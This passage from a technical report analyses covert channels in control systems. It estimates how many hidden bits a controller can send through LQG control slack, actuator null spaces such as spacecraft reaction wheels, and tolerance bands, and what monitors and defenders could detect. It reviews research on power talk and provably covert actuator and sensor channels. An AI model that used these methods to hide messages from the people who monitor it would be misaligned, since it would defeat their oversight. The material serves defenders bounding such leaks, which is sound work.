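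In the microscope example, a 1% loss means V = 0.01. The signal then has a standard deviation of 0.1 micrometres, a tenth of the drift's, and the capacity is ½ log₂ 1.01 ≈ 0.0072 bits per step. At ten steps a second, this comes to about 6,200 bits a day, or 775 characters of text. A 10% loss would allow about 0.069 bits per step, and a doubled cost 0.5 bits per step.

If the motor's effort is penalized, with G = 1, Γ and J* both rise to about 1.62, and the best controller corrects only 62% of the error at each step. A 1% loss is now larger in absolute terms, at 0.0162, but each unit of signal variance adds 2.62 to the loss instead of 1. The capacity falls to about 0.0044 bits per step, or 3,800 bits a day.

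The drift limits the rate because the receiver cannot tell a small deliberate movement from a random one in a single step, and must combine many steps to detect the signal. Since the loss grows with the square of the deviation, a 1% loss allows a deviation a tenth the size of the drift. But the information the receiver gains also depends on the square of the deviation, so for small signals the number of bits is roughly proportional to the loss.

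Whether a steadier plant leaks more depends on how the owner states the tolerance. If V is a fixed amount, halving Ψ roughly doubles the rate of a weak signal. If V is a percentage of J*, halving Ψ also halves V, and the capacity doesn't change. When G is zero, the percentage alone determines the capacity. Every such plant with one state and one actuator leaks at most 0.0072 bits per step at a 1% loss, however steady it is.

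### Several directions

A controller with several actuators can use the loss wherever it yields the most bits. Suppose the microscope also has a focus motor. Both axes drift by about a micrometre per step, but the owner weights focus errors 100 times as heavily as sideways ones. The lowest cost is now 1 + 100 = 101, so a loss of V = 1 is just under 1%. If the controller uses all of that loss on the focus axis, it can send 0.0072 bits per step, as before. If it uses all of it on sideways movement, it can send 0.5 bits per step, or 432,000 bits a day.

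The average squared sideways error doubles, but this is hard to see in the total error because focus errors make up most of it. An owner would notice the doubling if he set a separate limit for each axis.

The general rule is known as *water-filling*. Let g_i be the cost of one unit of signal variance in direction i, and let λ_i be how strongly that unit shows in the state relative to the disturbance. If the directions do not interact, the best variance for each is

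φ_i = max(α/g_i − 1/λ_i, 0),

where the controller chooses α, the water level, so that the total cost Σ g_iφ_i equals V. The capacity is ½ Σ log₂(1 + λ_iφ_i). Directions that are cheap and easy to see fill up first. In the example, the controller would not use the focus axis until V exceeded 99, when the total cost would have nearly doubled. If a direction shows in the state but costs nothing, the formula gives an infinite capacity.

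Chen and Gündüz state their closed formula for every LQG plant, but it is reliable only if a movement in one direction does not change how much a movement in another adds to the control cost. Their proof assumes that the best signals along the different directions are independent, which can fail when the directions interact in this way. For the microscope, both axes drift equally, so the formula can be applied along the axes or along the two diagonals. It gives 0.5 bits per step along the axes, which is correct, but only 0.014 along the diagonals. Chen and Gündüz derive the formula from a convex optimisation problem that includes these interactions, and an owner should solve that problem instead.

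### Noisy measurements

Real sensors are imperfect, so the controller usually has to estimate the state. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate with each new measurement. The receiver also has to estimate the state, using his own sensor and without knowing which actions the controller took.

Chen and Gündüz could find only a lower bound on the capacity in this case. They calculated the highest rate for policies that multiply the estimated state by a fixed number K and add a Gaussian signal, but they could not rule out that some other policy does better. Control and signalling also can no longer be optimized separately, because K affects how well the receiver can estimate the state. The best K for signalling therefore generally differs from the best K for control.

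A defender needs an upper bound on what a sender can achieve. Rips and Sabag (2025), in *Communication over LQG Control Systems*, derive one for the case where the controller and the receiver see the same noisy measurements. They turned the problem into a convex optimisation that ordinary software can solve, and proved that the bound equals the capacity for plants with one state, one input and one measurement, apart from some special cases. They have no general proof for larger plants, but in every example they simulated, including an unstable plant with three states, they found a policy that seemed to reach the bound.

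When the controller and the receiver have different sensors, a defender can use a looser limit. A controller or receiver with perfect sensors could always imitate one with noisy sensors, so the capacity for perfect sensors is still an upper limit, provided that V also includes the extra cost that the controller's sensor noise causes. In the basic microscope example, a position sensor with errors as large as the drift raises the lowest achievable cost from 1 to 1.62. With a further 1% loss, the limit is about 0.35 bits per step. This limit is valid but very loose, at roughly fifty times the figure for perfect sensors.

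### Codes, models and tests

At 0.0072 bits per step, each bit of a very long message takes an average of 139 steps, or 14 seconds. Sending a single bit alone by the simplest method at the same power takes about 540 steps, or nearly a minute, to bring the receiver's error rate down to 1%.

The theorem also requires the sender and receiver to know the plant's model. If the receiver has the wrong value for A or K, he subtracts the wrong amount from each state, and the error adds to the noise. Real plants have limited actuators and disturbances that are not perfectly Gaussian, so the result is only an estimate for them.

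The controller only has to keep its average cost within the limit, and the signal does not have to be undetectable. In the microscope example, the signal raises the variance of the stage's movements from 1 to 1.01, which a monitor who knew the normal drift could discover by watching for long enough. A monitor who also had the motor's commands could detect the signal immediately by computing −Kx for each step and comparing it with the command.

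Access to the motor's commands would help a receiver as much as it would help a monitor. The formula assumes he sees the signal only after the drift has obscured it. If he could instead read a log of the commands, precise to a thousandth of a micrometre, he could receive about 8.7 bits per step at the same 1% loss, 1,200 times as many as from the stage's position. It therefore matters who else can read a log that exposes the signal to a monitor.

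### Messages in robot motion

Researchers at the University of Cambridge have tested the same idea on real robots for a benign purpose. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes a hidden watermark that lets a company recognise its stolen control software from a robot's movements, even if it can only film the robot and not inspect it. Like the method tested on Cartpole and Pong, the watermark replaces the policy's own randomness, here with numbers that depend on a secret key, and each action, taken by itself, keeps the same probabilities as before.

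Amir and colleagues tested a marked control policy on a small wheeled robot driving to random targets while motion-capture cameras recorded it. They chose this simple task because a deviation would be hard to miss. Over 40 trials of 50 seconds each, they could reliably tell the marked policy from the unmarked one, and the marked policy performed about as well. In simulations, they also detected the mark from ordinary video. The cameras always had a clear, steady view, which a camera in a street or factory might not have.

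This watermark can only be detected as present or absent. *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (Chang, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows that robot motion can also carry messages. Four of the wheeled robots each transmitted 2 bits while driving to a goal, and the receiver decoded all 8 bits correctly after 10 seconds in each of 20 trials. Each robot sent 0.2 bits a second, or 0.004 bits per step at 50 control steps a second, which is close to the microscope's rates. The match is partly luck, since the robots' noise and performance standards are different, but the result shows that rates of this size are achievable with real motors and short messages. The receiver had the key and knew when each message began.

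Chang and colleagues compared performance in four simulations with and without a message. In a simulated football game, adding noise to the players' actions lowered their scoring rate from 1.00 to 0.88. With a message in the noise, the rate was 0.90, so the message did not visibly reduce scoring further. This agrees with the LQG result, where the loss in performance depends on the variance of the added signal and not on whether it carries a message.

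The other three tasks showed no detectable loss, but the tests were not very sensitive. In a simulated moon landing, the average score fell from 265.8 without noise to 253.8 with a message, a drop of 4.5%. Scores varied so much between landings that 50 runs could easily have missed a real loss of 10%. The experiments therefore can't show whether such a message would fit within a 1% tolerance.

The method hides a message's content, and someone without the key did no better than chance at reading it. It does not hide the message's existence, because the added noise is correlated from one step to the next, and an observer with recordings of the robot's normal movements could notice the difference. The researchers did not test how well a trained detector would do this.

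They tested whether random noise could block the message. In their simplest simulation, where an agent travels between goals, noise five times as strong as the signal reduced the share of correctly decoded messages from 100% to 16.5%, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. The agent's average distance from its goal rose by only 0.5%, because the random pushes cancelled out.

Halving the rate with the same defence would double the microscope's control cost, because the added noise would have to be as strong as the drift. The signal is already much weaker than the drift, so noise well below the drift would make little difference. If the owner then set the 1% tolerance against the higher cost, the sender could use a stronger signal and the rate would return to 0.0072 bits per step.

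## Actuator null spaces

In the microscope example, a hidden signal degraded performance because it moved the stage. But in many machines, the controller can change its commands without moving anything. If two tugs push a barge from opposite sides and both push harder by the same amount, the barge stays where it is, but anyone watching the tugs can see the change.

A machine is *overactuated* when it has more actuators than independent effects to control. Engineers often build machines this way on purpose, and Kirchengast, Steinberger and Horn's *Input Matrix Factorizations for Constrained Control Allocation* lists fault tolerance, maintenance, accuracy and quick response among the reasons. The *actuator null space* consists of the combinations of commands that cancel out and leave the total effect on the plant unchanged. The twelve pumps on one main had an on-or-off version of this, since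 starting one pump and stopping another left the flow the same. Actuators with continuous settings allow a continuous range of such offsetting changes.

### Dividing the work

*Control allocation* (Johansen and Fossen, 2013), a survey of the field, describes the usual control software for these machines as three layers. The top layer calculates the total forces and turning moments the machine needs. The middle layer, called control allocation, divides these among the actuators, and the bottom layer runs each actuator. Designers can write the top layer without knowing the actuators in detail, because the allocation layer handles actuator limits and faults, as well as secondary aims such as saving power or reducing wear. A reviewer who checked only the top layer would therefore miss signals sent through the middle one.

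For a linear machine, allocation means solving

v = Bu,

where v lists the k effects the top layer wants, u lists the commands to the m actuators, and B gives each actuator's contribution to each effect. If m is greater than k, infinitely many lists of commands produce the same v. The one with the smallest sum of squares is the least-norm solution, u = B⁺v. The matrix B⁺ = Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹ is the *pseudo-inverse* of B, and the formula holds as long as the k effects are independent. Every other solution has the form

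u = B⁺v + Nz.

Each column of N is a pattern of commands whose effects cancel, so BN = 0, and z sets how much of each pattern the controller adds. There are m − k independent patterns.

The smallest example is two motors on one shaft. If the shaft needs a torque of 10, the least-norm solution is 5 from each motor. The cancelling pattern is (1, −1), so z = 3 gives 8 and 2, and the shaft turns exactly as before.

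### Four wheels and three torques

Many spacecraft turn with reaction wheels, which are heavy discs on electric motors. When a motor speeds up its wheel in one direction, the rest of the spacecraft turns in the other. Three wheels can produce a torque around any axis if their own axes do not all lie in one plane. Most spacecraft carry at least one more in case a wheel fails. *Four Reaction Wheels Management*, by Kron, St-Amour and de Lafontaine, notes that engineers usually run only three of the four. The paper presents a way to run all four at once, which allows faster turns, for Proba-3, a European mission with two spacecraft that fly in formation.

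*Maximum Torque and Momentum Envelopes for Reaction Wheel Arrays*, by Markley, Reynolds and colleagues, gives the matrix for four wheels in a symmetric pyramid. Its rows are (s, s, s, s), (0, c, 0, −c) and (c, 0, −c, 0), where s and c are the sine and cosine of the angle between each wheel's axis and the base of the pyramid. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) gives zero in every row, so the spacecraft does not turn if wheels 1 and 3 speed up in one direction while wheels 2 and 4 speed up equally in the other. Markley and colleagues found that an angle of 35.26° makes the pyramid's weakest direction as strong as possible, and the figures below use this angle.

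Suppose the spacecraft needs a torque of 4 millinewton-metres (mN·m) around the axis of wheel 1. Wheel 1 can supply it alone, with commands (4, 0, 0, 0). The least-norm solution is (3, 1, −1, 1). A third solution, (2, 2, −2, 2), minimizes the largest command, and Markley and colleagues prefer it because it loads the wheels equally. An engineer could defend any of these solutions, which differ only by multiples of (1, −1, 1, −1).

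Each Proba-3 wheel can exert at most 5 mN·m, so starting from the least-norm solution, z can run from −4 to 2 before some wheel reaches its limit. A receiver who can tell apart values of z that differ by 0.3 could distinguish 21 levels, so each setting could carry log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. When the spacecraft needs a torque of T mN·m around this axis, the range of z is 10 − T wide, so a torque of 8 leaves 7 levels, or 2.8 bits. At a torque of 10, all four wheels are at their limits and z cannot vary.

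Extra wheels add cancelling patterns. Markley and colleagues mention two space telescopes, Swift and James Webb, that have six wheels each. Six wheels have three independent cancelling patterns, which together could carry about 13 bits per setting if each pattern had 21 levels.

Kron and colleagues tested how well the cancellation works in a detailed simulation. The spacecraft held still for 1,000 seconds, turned 180 degrees and later turned back. In one run the software left the null space alone, and in another it used it to bring the wheels to chosen speeds. The pointing errors were similar in both runs, and any effect on the spacecraft's job was too small to matter. However, the researchers compared plots of the error and did not look for the faint traces that a determined receiver might use.

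### How fast the wheels can signal

A null-space torque changes the speeds of the wheels without turning the spacecraft, and those speeds are limited. A Proba-3 wheel can spin at up to 526 radians per second. Kron and colleagues aim for half of this, 263, so that each wheel stays equally far from its top speed and from a standstill, where static friction would disturb the pointing.

A receiver who can measure the motor currents can read the torques directly from them. While the spacecraft holds still, the controller could send this receiver about 15,800 bits an hour by picking one of 21 torque levels between −3 and 3 mN·m every second. With random-looking data, the wheels would typically end the hour about 57 radians per second from their starting speeds, well within the margin. Over a day the drift would grow to about 280 radians per second, so the controller would sometimes have to bring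 the speeds back.

A receiver who can read wheel speeds only to the nearest 25 radians per second gets far less. He can distinguish 21 levels in the range from 13 to 513. Crossing that range takes 190 seconds at full torque, so a controller that allowed this long for each setting could send about 2,000 bits a day. Kron and colleagues reserve most of the torque for pointing and cap the null-space share at a tenth. Each change then takes ten times as long, and the rate falls to about 200 bits a day, compared with about 380,000 for the receiver who measured the currents when there was no such cap on torque.

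### Who can see the division of work

A receiver who sees only which way the spacecraft points learns nothing about z, however much or how fast it changes. Telemetry that includes wheel speeds would reveal it, as would a meter on the power supply. When all four wheels are spinning at 263 radians per second, speeding each of them up with a torque of 1 mN·m takes about 1 watt in total. Motors also warm up as they work, and a slightly unbalanced wheel shakes the structure at a frequency that rises with its speed.

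On the ground, anyone near a machine might hear some of these signs. Krishnamurthy, Khorrami and colleagues (2018), in *Process-Aware Covert Channels Using Physical Instrumentation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed that the physical emissions of actuators, sensors and mechanical structures can carry information to a remote receiver without altering how the system functions. This result does not depend on spare actuators, but they should make such emissions easier to vary, because the controller can greatly change how hard each motor works while keeping the total fixed.

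In a robot arm, the division of work is visible. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a gripper, and many arms have seven joints. The remaining freedom lets the elbow swing along an arc while the gripper stays still, much as a person can raise an elbow while holding a cup steady. If the arc is 60 cm long and a camera can distinguish positions 3 cm apart, the elbow has 21 positions, and each choice of position can again carry 4.4 bits. Inspecting the welds the arm makes would not reveal the signal. The cancelling pattern depends on the arm's current joint angles, so the controller has to recompute N as the arm moves.

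### Null space or unpenalised direction

Whether the elbow's position is part of the plant's state depends on the model. If the state includes only the gripper, swinging the elbow is a movement in the null space, and a receiver who sees the state learns nothing from it. If the state includes all seven joint angles, the receiver can see the swing. If the owner also doesn't care where the elbow is, the swing adds nothing to the control cost. It is then an *unpenalised direction*, and the capacity theorem for LQG control gives the opposite answer.

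This follows from λ and g, the visibility of a signal and the penalty on it in the water-filling rule. The λ values are the eigenvalues of BᵀΨ⁻¹B, where B now maps commands to changes in the state and Ψ is the covariance of the disturbance. For a null-space direction, Bz = 0, so λ = 0. Chen and Gündüz sum the capacity only over directions with positive λ, so a pure null-space signal contributes nothing, however much control effort it uses. For an unpenalised direction, λ is positive and g is zero, so the capacity is infinite even when the tolerable loss V is zero.

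The rate is infinite because the model has no physical limits. Suppose the microscope's stage can also rotate, and the owner does not mind because software straightens the picture. The stage drifts by about 0.1 degrees per step, and its motor can turn it by up to 10 degrees either way. A receiver with a perfect view could receive about 5.6 bits per step. This rate is finite, though nearly 800 times the rate on the sideways axis at a 1% loss, and doubling the motor's reach would add only about one bit. A camera that measured each turn to the nearest degree would distinguish 21 turns, or 4.4 bits.

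A cost on effort also makes the capacity finite. Chen and Gündüz point out that g is positive in every direction if G is positive definite, meaning that every combination of commands has a cost. But a very small cost still leaves a large capacity. If rotation is measured in units of its own drift, and each squared unit that the motor adds increases the cost by 0.0001, the 1% loss that allowed 0.0072 bits per step on the sideways axis allows a rotation signal ten times as strong as the drift. That signal carries 3.3 bits per step.

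The capacity of the reaction wheels also depends on how the model treats their speeds. In a model whose state is only the spacecraft's pointing and rotation, the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has zero capacity. Adding the wheel speeds to the state without penalising them makes the capacity infinite, and the torque and speed limits reduce it to figures like those above. Some designs do put requirements on the speeds. *Constrained reaction wheel desaturation and attitude control of spacecraft* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky, 2023) describes a way to control the pointing of a four-wheel spacecraft while slowing its wheels and keeping their speeds from crossing zero.

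### When the cancellation fails

A null-space signal can also leak into the plant's behaviour, because real actuators cancel each other only approximately.

*Saturation* is the simplest case. In the example with a torque of 4 mN·m, setting z to 3 gives commands of (6, −2, 2, −2). Wheel 1 can only reach 5, so the total drops from 4 to 3 and the spacecraft turns more slowly than it should. A common allocation method, the redistributed pseudo-inverse, fixes any saturated actuator at its limit and recalculates the others. Here it would give (5, −1, 1, −1), which restores the full torque and is the same as setting z to 2.

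Kirchengast and colleagues proved that when saturation leaves fewer free actuators than there are effects to produce, the method's commands can depend on how the designer split the plant's input matrix into two factors. That split is partly arbitrary, so two programs with no hidden signal could move the same spacecraft slightly differently. Solver tolerances cause similar innocent variation in electricity markets.

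Even when all the actuators are within their limits, opposite changes in command may not cancel at every moment if the actuators respond at different speeds. Suppose two motors on one shaft receive equal and opposite changes, and one takes 0.10 seconds to complete most of its change while the other takes 0.12. An unbalanced torque of up to about 7% of the change then acts briefly on the shaft. Kirchengast and colleagues distinguish *strong* redundancy, where different commands produce the same behaviour at all times, from *weak* redundancy, where they lead only to the same steady state. A room with both a radiator and underfloor heating is weakly redundant, since either can hold it at 20 °C but the floor takes longer to warm up. Someone who saw only the room temperature could tell from how it rose which one had come on.

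Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Time Constant*, used differences of this kind to identify equipment in a real water-treatment testbed. A motorised valve takes time to open, and the water then takes time to reach full flow. The researchers extracted eight features from these transients in the sensor readings and report that the features distinguished each actuator from the others. They wanted to catch intruders who forged commands or replayed old sensor data, and they also tested the method on attacks in the live plant.

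The sensors in this work measured the water, not the valves, so a receiver who sees only the process may still be able to tell which device acted. This weakens the earlier conclusion that twelve pumps on one main reveal nothing through the pressure, but does not overturn it. Valves in different parts of the testbed have different pipes around them, and twelve matching pumps side by side would be harder to tell apart. However, Ahmed and colleagues hypothesize that manufacturing imperfections give even similar devices different timings.

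They also designed a stronger defence in which the controller delays a valve by a random amount and the defender recovers the delay from the sensor readings. A replayed recording would contain the wrong delay. The controller is in effect sending a short message through the plant for the owner's benefit.

An error in B has a smaller and more lasting effect. If wheel 4 delivers 2% more torque than the model assumes, setting z to 2 leaves 0.04 mN·m unbalanced around its axis. The spacecraft begins to turn, and the pointing control has to correct it. A receiver who sees the pointing gets a faint copy of the signal, but the controller could have produced the same motion by commanding that small torque directly. The error is more useful to a monitor with a sensitive gyroscope, who could detect activity in the null space without data from the wheels.

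Correcting the model does not remove the null space, because four wheels that produce three torques always have at least one pattern that cancels. Here that pattern is roughly (1, −1, 1, −0.98). Better calibration therefore improves control but makes the pointing data less informative to the monitor.

If a wheel fails completely and the controller has detected the failure, the other three can supply the three torques in only one way, so the null space and the channel both disappear. If the controller has not detected it, the old pattern becomes (1, −1, 1, 0), which turns the spacecraft with a torque as large as one wheel's share. Quick diagnosis is therefore useful even apart from concerns about hidden signals. Cristofaro and Johansen (2013) developed methods for detecting which actuator in an overactuated system has a fault and reconfiguring the control around it.

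Further failures can restore this freedom, because engineers then turn to other kinds of actuators. Dennehy's *Spacecraft Hybrid (Mixed-Actuator) Attitude Control Experiences on NASA Science Missions* describes NASA's interest in combining actuators on ageing spacecraft with fewer than three working wheels. If a spacecraft used two wheels together with thrusters that could produce torque about all three axes, the controller would have five commands to set three torques, leaving two patterns of commands whose torques cancel. Using these patterns would burn fuel, however, so the choices would no longer be equally efficient.

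### Energy and wear

Most null-space choices have some drawback, even when every actuator works properly. A pattern that does not move the spacecraft can waste electricity or wear out bearings. As with the pumps, the choices are exactly equal only if the owner ignores such differences.

Engineers have used several criteria to choose among them. In the patent *Wheel Speed Control System for Spacecraft*, Reckdahl (2000) removes the null-space part of the wheels' motion to keep their speeds low. Kron and colleagues say that industry has used this approach for decades, but they steer the wheels to half speed instead. Blenden's thesis on wheels that also store energy, *Regenerative Power Optimal Reaction Wheel Attitude Control*, uses the null space to minimise power at each instant. The best z in one of these designs would be a poor choice in another.

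Some software lets users set the preference. LASP, a space laboratory at the University of Colorado, documents a module that drives the wheels to desired speeds through the null space. The desired speeds are an optional input and default to zero. Whoever controls that input can control z without changing the pointing software.

A preferred wheel speed gives a monitor a baseline. With the gains that Kron and colleagues planned for Proba-3, the wheels would approach their target speeds over roughly a thousand seconds. Null-space torques that changed every second would not affect the pointing, but they would look out of place to anyone who read the motor currents.

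Penalizing energy use turns the exact tie into a near-tie. Suppose the owner penalizes the sum of the squared torques, which is roughly proportional to the heat lost in the motor windings. For the torque of 4 mN·m, the least-norm commands (3, 1, −1, 1) have a sum of squares of 12, and the pattern adds 4z². If the owner accepts at most a 1% increase at every step, z must stay within about 0.17 of zero. The receiver who could distinguish values of z that differ by 0.3 can now tell only two settings apart, so each setting carries 1 bit instead of 4.4. A receiver whose meter could detect differences of 0.01 could still distinguish 35 settings, or 5.1 bits.

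## Tolerance bands around setpoints

With a penalty on energy, every departure from the best wheel torques worsens the controller's score. Many owners don't penalise departures. The owner of an archive, for example, might require the air to stay between 19.5 and 20.5 °C and accept any temperature in that range.

This range is a tolerance band. If the setpoint is r and the limits lie a distance h on either side of it, a value y costs nothing as long as

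|y − r| ≤ h,

and anything further away counts as a failure. Under a quadratic cost, an error of 0.4 °C would cost sixteen times as much as an error of 0.1 °C. In the archive both cost nothing, so the whole interior of the band is slack, even if the owner tolerates no loss whatsoever.

A controller can move a variable within its tolerance band without penalty, so these movements can carry a hidden signal. The limits of the band keep the signal's capacity finite, as the motor's range did for the microscope's rotating stage.

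### Deadbands and sensor noise

A *deadband* is a range of readings within which a controller leaves its actuators as they are. It belongs to the controller's procedure, not to the owner's standard as a tolerance band does. Suppose the archive's thermostat turns the heating on at 19.6 °C and off at 20.4 °C to keep the heater from switching every few seconds. The temperature drifts up and down through most of the tolerance band all day. Anyone who has the temperature record and knows the two switching points can predict every switch, so the drift carries no message.

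If the controller is allowed to move the switching points from hour to hour, its choice of points can carry a message. The deadband also helps hide the message, because a monitor used to seeing the temperature vary by 0.8 °C is unlikely to notice that the heater came on at 19.7 °C instead of 19.6 °C.

Sensor noise is error in a reading, not a deviation the controller is allowed to make. It usually reduces the capacity of a hidden signal, because a receiver with a noisy thermometer can distinguish fewer temperatures. But it can also widen the tolerance band in practice. If the owner's thermometer is sometimes wrong by 0.1 °C, a reading of 20.6 °C may come from a room at 20.5 °C, and an owner who wants to avoid false alarms will let it pass.

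### Counting the levels

A simple count gives a first estimate of how much a band can carry. If the band is W wide and the receiver can read differences of δ, the number of levels he can distinguish is about

N = W/δ + 1,

rounded down. The 1 is there because both ends count, just as a ruler one metre long with a mark every 10 cm has eleven marks. If the plant takes a time T to settle at a new level, the rate is

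R = log₂(N)/T.

The archive's band is 1 °C wide. A receiver that can read the temperature to 0.1 °C can distinguish 11 levels, from 19.5 to 20.5 °C, so each setting carries about 3.5 bits. If the room settles in 30 minutes, the controller can make 48 settings a day and send about 166 bits, or 20 characters of text. The receiver could be any device in the room with a thermometer, or a person who reads the log a month later.

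The heating bill would hardly change. Holding the room at 20.5 °C takes about 3% more heat than holding it at 20 °C when the outside air is at 5 °C, but with a message that looks random, the room is below 20 °C for as much time as it is above, so the differences cancel out.

The estimate assumes that the controller can hold the room exactly at each level. If sunshine and open doors move the temperature by up to 0.1 °C either way, the controller has to aim between 19.6 and 20.4 °C to stay inside the band, and neighbouring levels have to be more than 0.2 °C apart to be distinguishable. A spacing of 0.25 °C leaves room for four levels, which carry 2 bits per setting, or 96 bits a day.

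Published standards contain such bands. ANSI C84.1, the American standard for supply voltages, normally allows a 120-volt service to reach the customer at 114 to 126 V. If a utility adjusts the voltage in steps of 0.75 V, its regulator can produce only 17 levels in the band, so each setting carries at most 4.1 bits, even if a customer's meter reads to 0.1 V. The value of δ is therefore the larger of the smallest step the actuator can make and the smallest step the receiver can read.

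### Why slow plants leak slowly

Settling time affects the rate more than band width does, because the rate is inversely proportional to T but grows only with the logarithm of N. If the archive took an hour to settle, the rate would halve to 83 bits a day, whereas a band half as wide would still allow 124.

A more precise thermometer also raises the receiver's data rate only slightly, because the room must settle closer to each new temperature before he can read it. Suppose the room completes 63% of any change in the first ten minutes, and 63% of what remains in every further ten minutes. After a change across the whole band, it comes within 0.05 °C of the new level in 30 minutes, which is close enough for a thermometer that reads to 0.1 °C. A thermometer that reads to 0.01 °C distinguishes 101 levels, or 6.7 bits per reading, but the room then takes 53 minutes to come within the required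 0.005 °C. The resulting rate is 181 bits a day, 9% more than with the less precise thermometer.

These figures assume that the receiver waits for the room to settle. A receiver with a good model of the room could predict where the temperature is heading and subtract the remaining effect of the previous setting, like the receiver in the LQG model. The level count is therefore not an upper limit. Counting every reading as a separate symbol gives a safe one. If the log stores the temperature once a minute to the nearest 0.1 °C, no code can send more than 3.5 bits a minute, or about 5,000 bits a day. A real room would carry much less, because its temperature cannot move from one end of the band to the other in a minute.

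### Power talk

Electrical engineers have deliberately used a permitted voltage range for communication. A *microgrid* is a small local power network with its own generators, batteries and loads. In a direct-current microgrid, electronic converters connect the generators and batteries to a shared line, the bus, and regulate its voltage. In *Power Talk*, Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and colleagues (2015) proposed that the converters communicate by varying their voltage-control settings.

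Each converter follows a rule known as droop control. It sets its output voltage to

v_k − r_k i_k,

where v_k is a reference voltage, i_k is the current the converter supplies, and r_k is a *virtual resistance* that exists only in its software. A converter that supplies more current lowers its voltage, and this lets several converters share a load without exchanging messages. If two converters feed a load of resistance R, the bus settles at

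v = R(r₁v₂ + r₂v₁)/(R(r₁ + r₂) + r₁r₂).

With both references at 400 V, both virtual resistances at 2 ohms and a load of 100 ohms, the bus voltage is 396.0 V. If the first converter raises its reference to 401 V, the bus rises to 396.5 V, and if it lowers it to 399 V, the bus falls to 395.5 V. The second converter already measures the bus voltage, so it can read one bit from the difference.

*Multiuser Communication through Power Talk in DC MicroGrids* (2015), by Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and colleagues, extended the idea to any number of converters and tested it in simulation with these references and virtual resistances. For the simulation, the researchers required the bus to stay between 390 and 400 V and each converter to supply no more than 5 amperes. These limits are not a public standard. They define a "signaling space" as the set of all settings that respect the limits whatever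 the load. This space is the converters' slack, and it shrinks as more converters share the bus.

The main disturbance is the load. In the simulations it varied between 50 and 250 ohms, which by the formula moves the bus voltage of two converters between 392.2 and 398.4 V. This 6.2 V range is about six times the difference between the two symbols, so the receivers have to re-estimate the voltage of each symbol whenever somebody switches an appliance on or off. This works because loads change only occasionally and the voltage is steady in between.

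A converter that listens while several others transmit at once can work out how many of them sent a 1, but not which ones. Similarly, a monitor who sees only the bus voltage could notice that something was moving it inside its band, but could not identify the converter responsible.

*Secure and Resilient Low-Rate Connectivity for Smart Energy Applications through Power Talk* (Stefanović, Angjelichinoski and colleagues, 2017) reviews the method and reports that a bus typically settles in 1 to 10 milliseconds, which allows 100 to 1,000 symbols a second. Even at 100 symbols a second and with only two levels, the bus can carry 8.6 million bits a day, about 50,000 times as many as the archive can carry with eleven levels.

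In one example, six converters on a 48-volt bus exchange information about how much power each can supply, so that the cheapest ones can run first. Each voltage reading has a typical error of 0.05 V, but a converter averages 250 readings per bit, which reduces the error to about 0.003 V. The changes to the voltage reference ranged from 0.02 to 1 V. If the six virtual resistances are equal, changing one converter's reference by 0.02 V moves the bus by about 0.003 V, about the same as the remaining error. A 1 V change moves it by about 0.17 V, over fifty times the error.

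In this example, 4-bit messages gave the lowest generation cost. Shorter messages described the available power too roughly, and with messages longer than 5 bits most of the extra cost came from the signalling itself, because every voltage deviation also changes how much power the converters deliver. At 4 bits, power talk raised the cost of generation by less than 1% compared with free and perfect communication. Deviations that stay within the voltage band still add to the fuel bill, so an owner who limited both voltage and fuel costs would leave less slack than one who checked only the voltage.

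Stefanović and colleagues also simulated a microgrid whose converters normally coordinate by radio. When a jammer cut off one of them, the converters used the bus to report which neighbours they could still reach and to reorganise themselves. Power talk needs only new software, since the converters already have the hardware to send and receive. These features are useful in a microgrid, but they make a controller harder to isolate, because the channel survives the loss of the network and there is no modem to remove.

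Later work has moved from simulation to hardware and from the voltage level to its *ripple*, the small, fast fluctuation a converter produces as it switches on and off. *Power Line Communication vs. Talkative Power Conversion* (Hoeher, Leng and colleagues, 2025) gives reported rates of a few hundred to about a million bits a second for such systems. Converters usually switch 20,000 to 100,000 times a second, and a signal can be sent in the ripple without waiting for the bus voltage to settle. The tests so far have used low-voltage grids, and the field has no common protocol yet.

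In *Digital Twin Enabled Talkative Power Conversion*, Hoeher, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on laboratory converters, and the results agreed well with their simulations. They note that the ripple has to be small enough to meet power-quality requirements (W in the level count) but large enough for a receiver to detect the bits (δ).

### Hidden signals in physical processes

In several of the covert channels that Lamshöft lists, a hostile sender signals through the physical process itself. One uses the loads on power lines. *Wyner wiretap-like encoding scheme for cyber-physical systems* (2020) summarizes *Covert channel communication through physical interdependencies in cyber-physical infrastructures* (Garcia et al., 2014), in which attackers who have taken over several controllers in a power grid want to coordinate them without sending anything over a network. One controller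 operates relays that change how power flows through the grid, and another, possibly miles away, detects the change in its own measurements.

Garcia and colleagues used real industrial controllers but simulated the grid. The signals kept the grid within its normal operating thresholds, which are a large-scale tolerance band. Intrusion detection systems that inspect network traffic missed the signals because they produced none. A real grid would have unplanned changes in load, which interfere with power talk, and operators who might question why a relay had moved.

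Regulated plants often divide their equipment into zones and restrict what passes between them. Lamshöft describes International Atomic Energy Agency guidance for assigning a nuclear plant's digital equipment to security levels and monitoring every connection between levels. Some plants use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. In *The leaky actuator*, Herzberg and Kfir (2019) showed that a corrupt actuator in one zone can still send information to a sensor in another, because both are in contact with the same physical process. An attacker could then make the actuator malfunction and use the sensor to hide it.

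According to Lamshöft's summary, the message is hidden in the actuator's response time. Valves open at slightly different speeds, so a specification has to allow some variation, and an actuator that performs better than its specification can use the spare tolerance to carry the message. The slack is the tolerance in the component's data sheet, and the process itself can stay at its setpoint.

*The chatty-sensor* (Herzberg and Kfir, 2019) reverses the direction, with a corrupt sensor signaling to a corrupt actuator through an honest controller that relays the message without detecting it. The controller acts whenever a reading crosses a threshold, so the sensor can influence when it acts by introducing small errors into the readings. These errors look like those of an honest sensor with a similar specification. The noise that a specification permits is therefore a tolerance band that a corrupt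 sensor can use to signal.

Herzberg and Kfir call both channels provably covert. For the actuator, this means that, under certain assumptions, no present or future detection system could find the signal efficiently. Such a proof is stronger evidence of concealment than a test against a few existing detectors, but it depends on its assumptions about how honest devices behave. In the sensor paper, they compare the corrupted sensor with a typical one of similar specification. A monitor who had measured that particular sensor's errors before it was corrupted would have a better baseline and might notice the added noise.

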